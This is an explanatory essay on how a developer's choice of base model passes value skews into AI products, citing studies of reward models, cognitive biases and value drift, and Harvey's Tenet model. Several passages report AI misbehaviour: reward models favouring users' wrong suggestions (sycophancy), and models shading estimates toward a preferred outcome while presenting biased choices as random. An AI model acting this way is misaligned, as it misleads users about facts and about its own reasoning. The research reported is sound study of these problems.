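# Choosing a Foundation Model as a Decision About Values

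## What a developer chooses when choosing a base model

A foundation model is a large AI model that can serve as the starting point for many products. Training one from scratch costs more than most companies can afford, so the maker of a tutoring app or a legal assistant usually builds on a model that somebody else has trained. That starting model is the base model, whether or not its developer has already taught it to follow instructions. The upstream developer is the organisation that trained and released it. The downstream builder, or builder, adapts it or makes a product with it. The deployer, such as a law firm that buys a legal assistant, puts the finished system to use, often without having trained anything.

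Developers compare base models mainly on capability and cost. But a base model also tends to answer one way on questions where reasonable people differ, and some of these tendencies persist after the developer's own training. How much a developer can change them depends on the stage at which it intervenes.

### From pretraining to product

The upstream developer begins with pretraining. It gathers a very large collection of text and trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The text is full of opinions, and nobody grades the ones that appear in the network's output at this stage, but the developer does decide which sources and languages to include and in what proportions. The resulting network, called a pretrained checkpoint, can continue a passage fluently but does not reliably answer questions.

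The builder has no say in any of this and often cannot find out what happened. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) attributes the scarcity of research on the effects of pretraining data to the data's "confidential, proprietary nature". Even among downloadable models, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Ahrabian's team examined the data indirectly, by computing the probability different models assigned to a sample of a million documents. Successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the most similar results, which suggests that Alibaba reused much of its data. A builder who upgrades within one family may therefore get much the same pretraining text again.

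Post-training is all the training that follows, whoever does it, and the upstream developer usually does the first round. It tends to start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Then comes preference optimisation: people, or other models, compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more frequent. Many developers do this through a reward model, a second model that scores answers. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score for answer *y* to prompt *x*, the most popular method assumes that a rater prefers answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ with probability

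$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' recorded choices as well as possible. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

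Post-training is the first stage at which developers deliberately address much of what people mean by a model's values, such as what to refuse or how to handle a political argument. The upstream developer writes the guidelines and picks the raters. A builder can sometimes start from the model as it was before this stage, since some developers publish the pretrained checkpoint alongside the finished model, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. Developers less often publish checkpoints from between the post-training steps.

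The builder next fine-tunes the model, and its options depend on the kind of access it has. An open-weight model is one whose weights (its parameters) others can download, run and train further. (Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, reserve "open source" for models that also come with code and training data.) With a closed model, the builder sends requests to the upstream developer's servers through an API, a programming interface, and gets answers back. Some developers sell a fine-tuning service for their closed models, but the builder can use only the methods the service allows and never holds the resulting weights. With open weights, the builder can train the model in any way its licence and budget permit. It can also use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. The builder has then in effect chosen two upstream models, because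 the model being trained learns habits from the one that produced the examples.

The builder's remaining option is to add a system prompt or filters around the model, neither of which changes its parameters. A system prompt is a block of instructions that the software puts before every conversation, for example to act as a patient maths tutor and avoid politics. A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that blocks certain requests or answers. The builder controls both, although a closed model may also come with its upstream developer's filters. A filter can block a slanted answer but cannot write a fair one, and a system prompt works best in situations its author foresaw.

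Only 10% of AI developers did any post-training in 2026, up from 6% a year earlier, and 91% of those relied on outside partners. The other 90% put little more than a prompt and a filter between users and whatever leanings the base model has. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news article, cites these figures from a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures.

### What a value skew is

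A value skew is a systematic leaning in what a model favours, recommends or refuses on questions that facts alone do not settle. For example, thousands of people might ask a career-advice app whether to take a better-paid job far from an ageing parent, and the app might nearly always recommend the job. Or a writing assistant might draft a persuasive essay for stricter immigration rules but refuse to draft one for looser rules. One such answer is weak evidence of a skew, because a systematic leaning must hold across many questions and rewordings.

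The definition leaves out several failures that builders already test for. An assistant that gives the wrong time limit for a negligence claim has made a factual error, which can be checked against the statute. One that misses a termination clause on page 90 lacks capability. If text hidden in an uploaded document can make the assistant send client files to a stranger, that is a security flaw. Nearly everyone would agree on the correct outcome in these cases, so a test can have an answer key. The question about the job and the parent has no answer key, which is why a model can score near the top of every accuracy benchmark and still have a strong skew. The two kinds of failure can overlap, as when a model declines to describe a well-documented massacre and so both leaves out facts and takes a side.

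### How builders choose

Discussion of base models in 2026 is mostly about cost. Lower cost was the main reason the executives in Kulp's *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (2026) were drawn to open weights. Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear also wanted faster responses and less exposure to a lab that might release a competing product. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI pointed to financial and health-care firms that need to keep data on their own machines. Open models averaged about $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones about $0.70, according to Menlo figures reported by 观察者网. Setting up an open model also costs money, because someone has to host and evaluate it.

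Some companies don't compare models before choosing one. In the September 2026 survey for VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 27% of the enterprises that answered could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

Estimates of how widely open-weight models are used depend on what is counted. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that their share of the tokens enterprises processed on the data platform Databricks rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November. Vercel, which runs a gateway to many suppliers' models, put the share at 36% of tokens in July but only about 9% of spending. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026) put it at 19% of enterprise usage and 4% of spending. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, which sells closed models.

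Token counts probably overstate how widely companies have adopted open models, because companies have good reason to send bulk work to the cheapest model. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production in June, when such models had 29% of Vercel's tokens. In August, Kulp still called them "far from the norm." Open models' share of usage is rising in the Databricks, Vercel and Menlo Ventures figures, but Menlo found that their share of spending remains at 4%. In Menlo's data, Chinese developers received 89% of US enterprises' spending on open models, and Moonshot AI's Kimi models alone accounted for 61%.

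Developers may not search very hard for the best base model even on capability, which should be the easiest criterion to get right. In December 2024, about half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench, the most popular leaderboard for reward models, used one of Meta's Llama 3 models as their base. Ahrabian and colleagues tested this default by training reward models from 40 chat models, none larger than about 10 billion parameters, on the same preference data and comparing each with the Llama model in its size class. The best alternative beat Llama by 3% to 14%, and models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families consistently beat it.

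A builder could not easily have identified the best base models from published benchmarks. Many benchmarks correlated with the results at 0.8 or more, but ranking by any single one missed many of the best bases. The upstream developer's post-training also mattered. Starting from a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, rather than the pretrained checkpoint, raised the reward model's score by 15.5%, and the later preference and reinforcement-learning steps lowered it by 3% to 5%.

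The models and dataset were small, so the exact figures may not carry over to the far larger base models of 2026. RewardBench also measures only agreement with a labelled right choice, so it doesn't show which way a reward model leans where people would disagree about the label. Other experiments have found that reward models also inherit values from their base.

### Harvey's choice of Kimi K3

On 20 August 2026, the legal AI company Harvey announced Tenet, its first in-house model, which it built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Until then, Harvey had run its customers' work through models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, and OpenAI is one of its investors. Another American company, the coding company Cursor, had already built its Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, as Moonshot confirmed in March in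 a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced.

Harvey says it prepared about 1,750 simulated assignments to train the model. Each had a short instruction like one a partner might give, a client file with the legal issues scattered through it, and an expert checklist averaging 50 pass-or-fail points. The model attempted each assignment several times, a second model graded the attempts against the checklist, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made the better attempts more likely. Harvey trained a LoRA, a comparatively small set of added weights that adjusts the whole network, and left K3's own parameters unchanged. The work took two months on about 150 Nvidia B300 processors and used no customer data.

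Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. Two months of training before 20 August would therefore have begun before the public could get the model. Harvey does not explain whether it had early access or counted earlier runs in the two months.

Tenet met every point on the checklist in 19.7% of the test tasks, compared with 10.8% for unmodified K3, and cost $5.92 per task, compared with $5.62 for K3. These figures come from Fireworks AI, which supplied the training platform and so has an interest in the results.

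Why K3, though? The reasons Harvey gives are reasons for using open weights in general: lower token prices, and the wish to let law firms "own their intelligence". It does not explain why it preferred K3 to other open models, although it trained versions of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8 for other parts of the same project. Capability is a fair guess. Moonshot AI cites a test in which K3 came first on Harvey's own benchmark with 26.7%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 14.2%. (The distance between that 26.7% and the 10.8% above probably reflects different graders and surrounding software.)

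The licence may have been a drawback. Companies that offer models as a service and take in more than $20 million over twelve months need a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to the clause that Willison quotes. The Next Web puts Harvey's annualised revenue above $350 million.

Harvey published results on legal tasks, legal knowledge and cost, but nothing on K3's values. It reported no test of what the model favours or refuses, and did not mention the state censorship that affects Kimi and DeepSeek models on some political topics. Training did involve some judgement, since the checklists cover recommendations and ratings of how serious a problem is, but it did not correct whatever the checklists leave out. The grader was also a Moonshot model, Kimi 2.6, which Harvey picked for quality and efficiency. Moonshot's earlier choices therefore affect Tenet through both the base model and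 the grader, though marking each point pass or fail leaves the grader limited room for judgement.

Perhaps none of this matters for the work in question, as Nowlan thought in SmartBear's case. He told Kulp that models can carry their creators' biases, but that routing a technical workflow "probably wouldn't be too tainted" by political beliefs. The same seems true of much contract review, but not of an asylum claim from Xinjiang or an opinion on sanctions. Harman Kaur, the chief technology officer of the security company Tanium, was less sure. She said that Chinese open-weight models "tend to perform better" but wondered whether her company wanted to provide them to customers. Her doubt may have as much to do with security or reputation as with values, but better performance would not resolve it.

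Such doubts can also matter more when the candidates are close. According to Mozilla, in September 2026 the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on a capability index, at 60% of the price. A developer choosing between near-equals needs another basis for the decision, and at present that is usually cost. Should developers also consider what a model favours and refuses?

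## How reward models inherit the values of their base

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, that a developer's choice of base is "as much a consideration of values as of performance". Most of their evidence concerns reward models. In their experiments, reward models that learned from the same ratings but started from different bases usually scored answers differently. Their scores should have been much the same, because a reward model is meant to stand in for the people who rated the answers.

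Reward models could inherit their base's values because developers build them from existing language models. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to take a model that already follows instructions and replace its last layer, which produces a probability for every token, with one that produces a single number. The new layer starts untrained, but every layer beneath it comes from the base.

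### Scoring every possible word

The method comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). The team tested ten open-weight reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model only scores answers that someone supplies, so they had each model score every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2), then sorted the tokens by score. This exhaustive token search covers every possible one-token answer, so nobody has to guess which answers are worth trying. Much of each ranking is junk, because the vocabularies also contain word fragments, emoji and scraps of computer code.

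One developer trained two of the ten models on the same preference data but built one on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", with "wonder" and "hope" close behind. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, at 3.36, only slightly above "LOVE" at 3.25, and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery".

One pair of models is weak evidence, and the statistics in the 2025 paper were less clear. The base model alone accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how closely two models' rankings agreed, but a model's position on the RewardBench leaderboard accounted for far more. In the best-fitting regression, the coefficient was 0.69 for leaderboard position and 0.05 for the base. With all the factors included, the effect of the base was not significant at the usual threshold. The two factors are hard to separate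 in this sample because the three largest Gemma-based models all ranked above every Llama-based one on the leaderboard.

### Agency and communion

The 2026 paper tested the same ten reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3, with more questions. It also interpreted the rankings more objectively, using word lists that psychologists had already validated. The main list, the Big Two dictionary, contains agency words, which relate to a person's own goals ("success", "skills", "capability"), and communion words, which relate to relationships with others ("love", "friends"). The second list, the Moral Foundations Dictionary, groups words under authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Each reward model ranked 263 words from the first list and 2,040 from the second.

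Half of the 54 questions asked for the greatest, best or "most good" thing and half for the worst, most terrible or "most bad", with small changes in the rest of the wording. The negative half serves as a control because the 2025 paper found that most of these reward models give higher scores to common words, whether the question asks for the best thing or the worst. A family of models might therefore rank agency words highly just because they were frequent in its training text. If the family really favours agency, it should rank those words high as the best thing and low as the worst.

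The table shows which family ranked each kind of word higher, according to Christian and colleagues.

| Words about | As the greatest thing | As the worst thing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama | Gemma |
| Communion | Gemma | Llama |
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Fairness | Llama | No significant difference |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |

When the prompt asks for "the worst thing", the differences between Llama-based and Gemma-based models reverse, as they should, for words about agency, communion and care, but not for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity. Llama-based models still rank authority words higher than Gemma-based ones do, which looks more like a general tilt towards those words than a view about authority. The team used agency and communion as its case study for the rest of the paper because that contrast was clear.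 This is reasonable, but it means that the later findings about "values" rest on a single contrast.

The paper reports a difference between the families with a Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43, which it calls medium. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread around them. At a *d* of 0.4, the two families' rankings still overlap a great deal. If both sets of rankings follow a bell curve, one drawn at random from the higher family beats one drawn from the lower family about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

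The top of the ranking matters more than the average, because tuning pushes a language model towards the answers that score highest. The ten best-scoring tokens for Gemma-based reward models included, on average, 5 communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based ones, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so they lean towards agency only by comparison with Gemma.

### Tracing the skew to pretraining

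Comparing the ten downloaded reward models cannot show where a difference comes from, because their developers used different data and methods. Christian and colleagues therefore examined the language models that the reward models were built on. They measured the probability that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B each assigned to 82 nouns from the Big Two list as answers to the same questions. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same split as the reward models, including the reversal on negative questions.

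The pretrained checkpoints also differed. The statistical signal was a little weaker than after instruction tuning (an *F* of 43.2, compared with 58.3), but both results were far beyond chance. Meta's and Google's post-training seems to have left an existing difference in place. The paper does not identify what in the pretraining produced it.

### What a reward does to a skewed base

A skew in the base can reach a product by two routes. On the first, the reward model can be perfectly fair. Preference optimisation usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, without which training tends to find gibberish that happens to score well. If π<sub>base</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the starting model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward, then the model that best balances reward against penalty is

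$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here β sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty, and *Z<sub>x</sub>* rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. The reward multiplies the base's probabilities and does not replace them. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes *Z<sub>x</sub>* and leaves the odds between them:

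$$\frac{\pi_r(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2 \mid x)} \times e^{\beta\,(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}$$

Suppose the odds of answering "Love" rather than "Freedom" are 4 to 1 for one base and 1 to 4 for another. A builder who wants an even-handed product finds a reward that brings the first base's odds to 1 to 1, which means dividing them by 4. The same reward also divides the second base's odds by 4, which lowers them to 1 to 16. If these were the only two possible answers, the first product would output "Love" half the time and the second about 6% of the time.

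The odds in the two models differed by a factor of 16 before training, and they still do afterwards. A shared reward cannot change that factor, but a strong one can make it irrelevant. If the reward divided the odds of "Love" by 1,000, both models would say "Freedom" more than 99% of the time and no user would notice a difference. The base should therefore matter most where the reward is nearly neutral. That probably includes many questions on which the raters were split, since a reward model trained on split ratings learns to score the two answers about equally.

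Real training only approximates this formula, and some kinds of post-training don't follow it at all. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on evenly balanced opinions. Direct preference optimisation left the models close to their starting preference, as the formula predicts, but a further round of SFT could remove that preference.

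### Treating the difference between two models as a reward

The same formula can be run in reverse. For any two models π₁ and π₂, one can ask what reward would turn the first into the second:

$$\beta\,r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + \log Z_x$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the log-ratio is enough to rank the answers. Christian and colleagues therefore treated the difference between Gemma and Llama as a reward model and ran an exhaustive token search on it.

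The raw log-ratio has a practical flaw. If one model gives a meaningless token a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a billion, the log-ratio is 6.9. For a word whose probability rises from 20% to 80%, it is only 1.4. The junk token would come out on top even though neither model would ever produce it. The team's solution was to weight each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. Writing *p* and *q* for the probabilities under the first and second model, the mixture-weighted log-ratio is

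$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The word that rose from 20% to 80% now scores 0.69, and the junk token scores about three billionths.

To check that the measure detects a real change in values, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer their positive questions with ten words such as "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". They then compared the fine-tuned model with the original using eight candidate measures. The mixture-weighted version ranked all ten words in its top ten. A version weighted by the second model's probability alone did equally well, but the researchers preferred the mixture because swapping the two models reverses its ranking.

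On the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest in the move from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B among the 85,517 tokens that the two vocabularies share. "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with the size of either model. These comparisons cover only two words and one question, but the results from larger models matter because the researchers' own reward models were all small.

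A log-ratio may not behave like a trained reward model. According to *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, rewards computed from a language model's log-ratios tend to generalise worse than those from a dedicated scoring layer. It is therefore safer to use the log-ratio to describe how two models differ on a particular question than to predict how either would score unfamiliar text.

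### When the reward is skewed too

The Love and Freedom example assumed that both bases received the same reward. But the reward model is also built on a base, and the skew it inherits is the second way a base's values reach the product. Suppose a reward that matched the raters' choices would divide the odds of "Love" by 4, but the reward model's base leans towards "Love", so its reward only divides them by 2. The language model that started at 4 to 1 then ends at 2 to 1, although the raters wanted even odds.

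Builders have a reason to use one family for both the reward model and the language model, which would make the two skews add up. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) cites results from RewardBench's successor in which tuning worked better when the two models shared a base.

Preference data can also introduce skews unrelated to the base. In the 2025 paper, the "love" model and the "freedom" model both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The paper suggests that this comes from the training data, in which such words may appear disproportionately in the answers that raters rejected.

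### Training on identical data

To find out whether the base causes the difference between reward models, Christian and colleagues trained their own from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They kept everything else the same, including the preference pairs, the settings and the two passes through the data. Every run used LoRA, as Harvey did for Tenet. They trained one pair of reward models on about 77,000 comparisons published by the AI company Skywork, and the others on samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection called Unified Feedback.

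In the Skywork runs, the team saved a copy of each reward model every 1,000 steps and ranked the Big Two words again. The gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four copies, and stopped narrowing roughly a third of the way through training. As expected, the Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "families" and "marriages" higher and "accuracy" lower. The data moved both models towards similar scores but did not fully close the gap between them.

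This is stronger evidence than the comparison of downloaded models. The runs did not differ in developer, data or leaderboard position, so these cannot explain the gap. The two bases do differ slightly in size.

Training on more data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, and it mattered little which collection the data came from. Mitigating the difference takes an estimated 100,000 preference pairs or more, and the whole Skywork collection has fewer than that. The estimate depends heavily on the largest run, which used 106,000 pairs, about an eighth of the roughly 850,000 comparisons in Unified Feedback. It would be useful to know the effect of training on the rest.

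Two results don't fit the idea that 100,000 pairs are enough. In an exploratory extension, the team trained reward models on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, which favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma. Qwen's distance from the other models did not shrink during the Skywork run and may have grown. A gap between Qwen and Llama also remained at the largest amount of data.

The other exception is a pair of Gemma- and Llama-based reward models that still showed a large gap after an outside team trained them on more than 630,000 preferences. One proposed explanation is that their training method, which deliberately preserves the base's ability to generate text, may also preserve its biases. These models come from the developer behind the original "love" and "freedom" pair, so an unusual training method may partly explain that contrast too.

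A builder who wants to correct a specific skew probably shouldn't rely on the figure of 100,000. General preference data mostly compare more and less helpful answers, and few of the comparisons set freedom against love. Targeted data can work much faster. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, 1,000 pairs were enough to make reward models favour harmful responses, and the reward models shifted far more than language models trained on the same pairs. Presumably a builder could correct a skew with a similarly small set, but would have to know about the skew first. It is also unclear whether training all the weights instead of a LoRA would have closed the gap sooner, as the 2026 paper did not compare the two.

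### From one word to a product

The weakest part of the case is the step from ranking one-word answers to questions like "what is the greatest thing ever?" to predicting what an assistant tells its users. Christian and colleagues write that the bias shows in downstream behaviour, but their evidence is the list of top-scoring tokens. They did not use their reward models to tune a language model and then examine what it wrote. The 2025 paper was more cautious, saying it was unclear how a reward model's quirks combine with the base and the drift penalty during real tuning.

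The 2025 paper includes some evidence on longer answers, from an algorithm that starts with a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps in others that raise the score. The results resembled the one-word findings, and "LOVE" again appeared among the highest-scoring short answers. But the only reward model the paper names for these searches is based on Gemma, so they provide little evidence about whether Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models differ on longer answers.

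Preferences in short answers often fail to carry over to a new setting. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 4,442 requests, such as choosing a random popular butterfly, and repeated each one 30 times. On about half of the requests, a model gave the same answer at least 20 times. They then put the same choice in 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Only about a quarter of the strong preferences carried over. The 54 questions about the greatest and worst things don't test whether preferences carry over to a new setting, because they change the wording but always ask for the same thing.

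The preferences that survived, however, were more likely to come from pretraining. Vo and colleagues could check this for Olmo 3 because its developer publishes every training stage. For the most robust preferences, the model gave the same top answer as its pretrained checkpoint 62% of the time, compared with 21% for the least robust. Choosing a butterfly has little to do with morality, but the pattern is what one would expect if pretraining leaves some stable preferences and later stages add many that depend on the phrasing.

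*Value Leakage* (2026) also provides direct evidence that a model's preferences can affect its answers to ordinary questions. It asked models for numerical estimates and told them that a result above or below some threshold would trigger a donation to a good cause. Most models' estimates shifted toward the side that triggered the donation. When asked to pick a leisure activity at random, GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick ones they had rated highly, and mostly presented the choice as random. These tests did not compare base models, but they make it harder to dismiss a model's stated preferences as having no effect on its behavior.

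A single test of a reward model can mislead in either direction. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) examined 27 reward models, five of them closely. The model that appeared least biased on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another. Prompt format also affected results, and one model's accuracy on a set of everyday moral judgements rose from 39% to over 99% when the prompt spelled out what was wanted. Christian's team varied the wording of its questions but kept to one format, and another format might have produced a larger or smaller gap between the families.

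### Evidence from other teams

No other team seems to have repeated the training runs yet, although the code and the trained models are public. Christian and colleagues cite concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues, who also found that gaps between bases narrow during training but do not close.

Fein and colleagues come closest to an independent check. They measured sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user, in two reward models that Skywork had trained with the same procedure, one on Llama 3.1 8B and one on Qwen3 8B. On questions that each reward model could judge correctly on its own, the Llama-based one favoured a user's wrong suggestion 31% of the time and the Qwen-based one 24%. The base made a difference here too, and sycophancy matters more to users than a preference for the word "freedom".

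In the same experiment, a reward model that the Allen Institute for AI had built on Llama 3.1 8B sided with the mistaken user 58% of the time. Models from two developers using the same base therefore differed by 27 points, compared with 7 points between one developer's models on two different bases. The questions varied slightly between models, so the comparison is rough, but training appears to have affected sycophancy more than the base did.

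### As much as performance?

Taken literally, the claim that the choice of base model is as much about values as about performance would require measuring both on the same bases, which the 2026 paper does not do. There is no obvious way to weigh the benchmark gains that Ahrabian and colleagues got from switching base against a *d* of 0.4 in word rankings.

A builder cannot infer a reward model's values from its performance. All ten models in the 2026 paper did well on RewardBench, yet their values differed by model family. Across 24 models, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that higher benchmark scores correlated with avoiding racial stereotypes (0.56) but with less avoidance of gender stereotypes (−0.37). A developer who picks the top-ranked model is therefore also picking leanings that the ranking doesn't measure.

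How much this should worry a company depends on what it trains. A company that trains its own reward model on a modest set of general preferences is in the position the paper describes, and has good reason to check what that model scores highly. Most companies never train a reward model or do any post-training at all. For them, the relevant finding is that the split between the Llama and Gemma language models themselves was present before post-training and remained after it.

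## When later training keeps or overwrites a model's values

The difference between Llama and Gemma survived Meta's and Google's post-training, but presumably neither company was trying to remove it. A builder needs to know what its own training will do to such a leaning. Four studies address this and seem to disagree. In two, the base model mattered more than the later training data. In the other two, a modest amount of supervised fine-tuning set or reset a model's opinions.

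### Swapping the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studies cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. For example, a model shows the framing effect if it prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, though the two are equivalent. Cognitive biases are not values, because there is a correct way to respond, which in this case is to treat the two descriptions alike. The study is relevant here because its design separates the effect of the base model from the effect of the instruction data.

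The team scored each bias by giving a model matched pairs of prompts. To test anchoring, they asked the model how much of a budget to allocate, once directly and once after asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1, which is positive if the model shows the same bias as people. After their original instruction tuning, Google's T5-11B and the Allen Institute's OLMo-7B had scores with opposite signs on two biases. On the certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure outcomes, T5 scored 0.17 and OLMo −0.13. On one form of belief bias, in which how believable a conclusion is affects how the argument is judged, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32.

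The researchers then trained each model separately on both instruction datasets: Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks that Google had used for T5, and Tulu-2, a set of conversations that the Allen Institute had used for OLMo. They ran each combination with three random seeds and measured 32 biases. If the instruction data caused the biases, models trained on the same dataset should have had similar biases.

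Instead, models resembled others with the same base. The team measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when models in a group are close to each other and far from other models. The score was 0.104 when models were grouped by base, 0.028 when grouped by instruction data, and 0.014 on average for random groups. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fully fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or another conversation dataset.

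A score of 0.104 is still low. Models with different bases were on average only about 12% further apart than models that shared one. Random variation also had a considerable effect. When the team retrained each base on its original data and averaged the bias scores across the three seeds, the averages correlated with the released model's scores at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the experiment shows an effect of the base as a whole, which can't be attributed to the pretraining text alone. That is enough for a builder, who has to choose between whole bases.

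### Politeness under eight training recipes

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured something closer to a value, namely how a model balances honesty against kindness. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The prompt gives the expert's real opinion, from one to five stars, and the model picks which of eight options, such as "amazing" or "not terrible", the expert would say.

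To turn these choices into weights, the team used an existing model of human politeness. It assumes that a speaker whose real opinion is *s* chooses remark *u* with probability

$$P(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\,\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}\,]\big)$$

The informational term, *U*<sub>inf</sub>, is higher when the listener can work out the real rating from the remark. The social term, *U*<sub>soc</sub>, is higher when the listener will infer a good rating. The presentational term, *U*<sub>pre</sub>, is higher when the remark makes the speaker seem as honest or kind as they want to seem. The three weights ω measure how much each goal counts, and α measures how consistently the speaker pursues them.

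The researchers estimated these weights repeatedly during training for eight recipes, which combined two base models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two preference datasets and two algorithms. UltraFeedback rewards truthfulness and following instructions, while Anthropic's HH-RLHF places more emphasis on harmlessness. The algorithms were direct preference optimisation (DPO) and PPO, a standard method for training against a reward model.

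Under every recipe, Qwen put more weight on information and less on presentation than Llama did. As expected, UltraFeedback raised the informational weight in both models, and HH-RLHF raised the social weight. But each model shifted from its own starting point, and the gap between them remained. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, so longer training with the same recipe would probably not have closed the gap.

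One exception is the mix of honesty and kindness that the speaker in the politeness model wants to project, measured on a scale where 1 is all honesty. With PPO, all four combinations of base model and data ended near 0.7, but with DPO, Qwen went almost to 1 and Llama stayed lower. The choice of algorithm can therefore decide whether a difference between base models remains after training.

Alibaba and Meta had also instruction-tuned their bases before the experiment, so the difference could have come from their post-training. Murthy and colleagues write only that the base and its pretraining data "may have an outsized impact". They also trained for a single pass through the data.

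### Instruction data that sets a model's stances

The contrary evidence starts with *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which measured models' opinions on contested public questions. The researchers wrote 550 prompts, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, based on questions that people in 75 countries had put to chatbots. Each model answered every prompt five times in its own words. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic, and two of the researchers agreed with its classification on 92 of the 100 answers they checked.

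The team fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on one of two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains synthetic tasks that teach a model to follow instructions.

Training the same model on the two datasets produced different opinions. When Llama 3 3B trained on WildChat, the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, and it came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. Although nobody built either dataset to teach a position on immigration, these results match what the datasets contain. Among the examples that resembled the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

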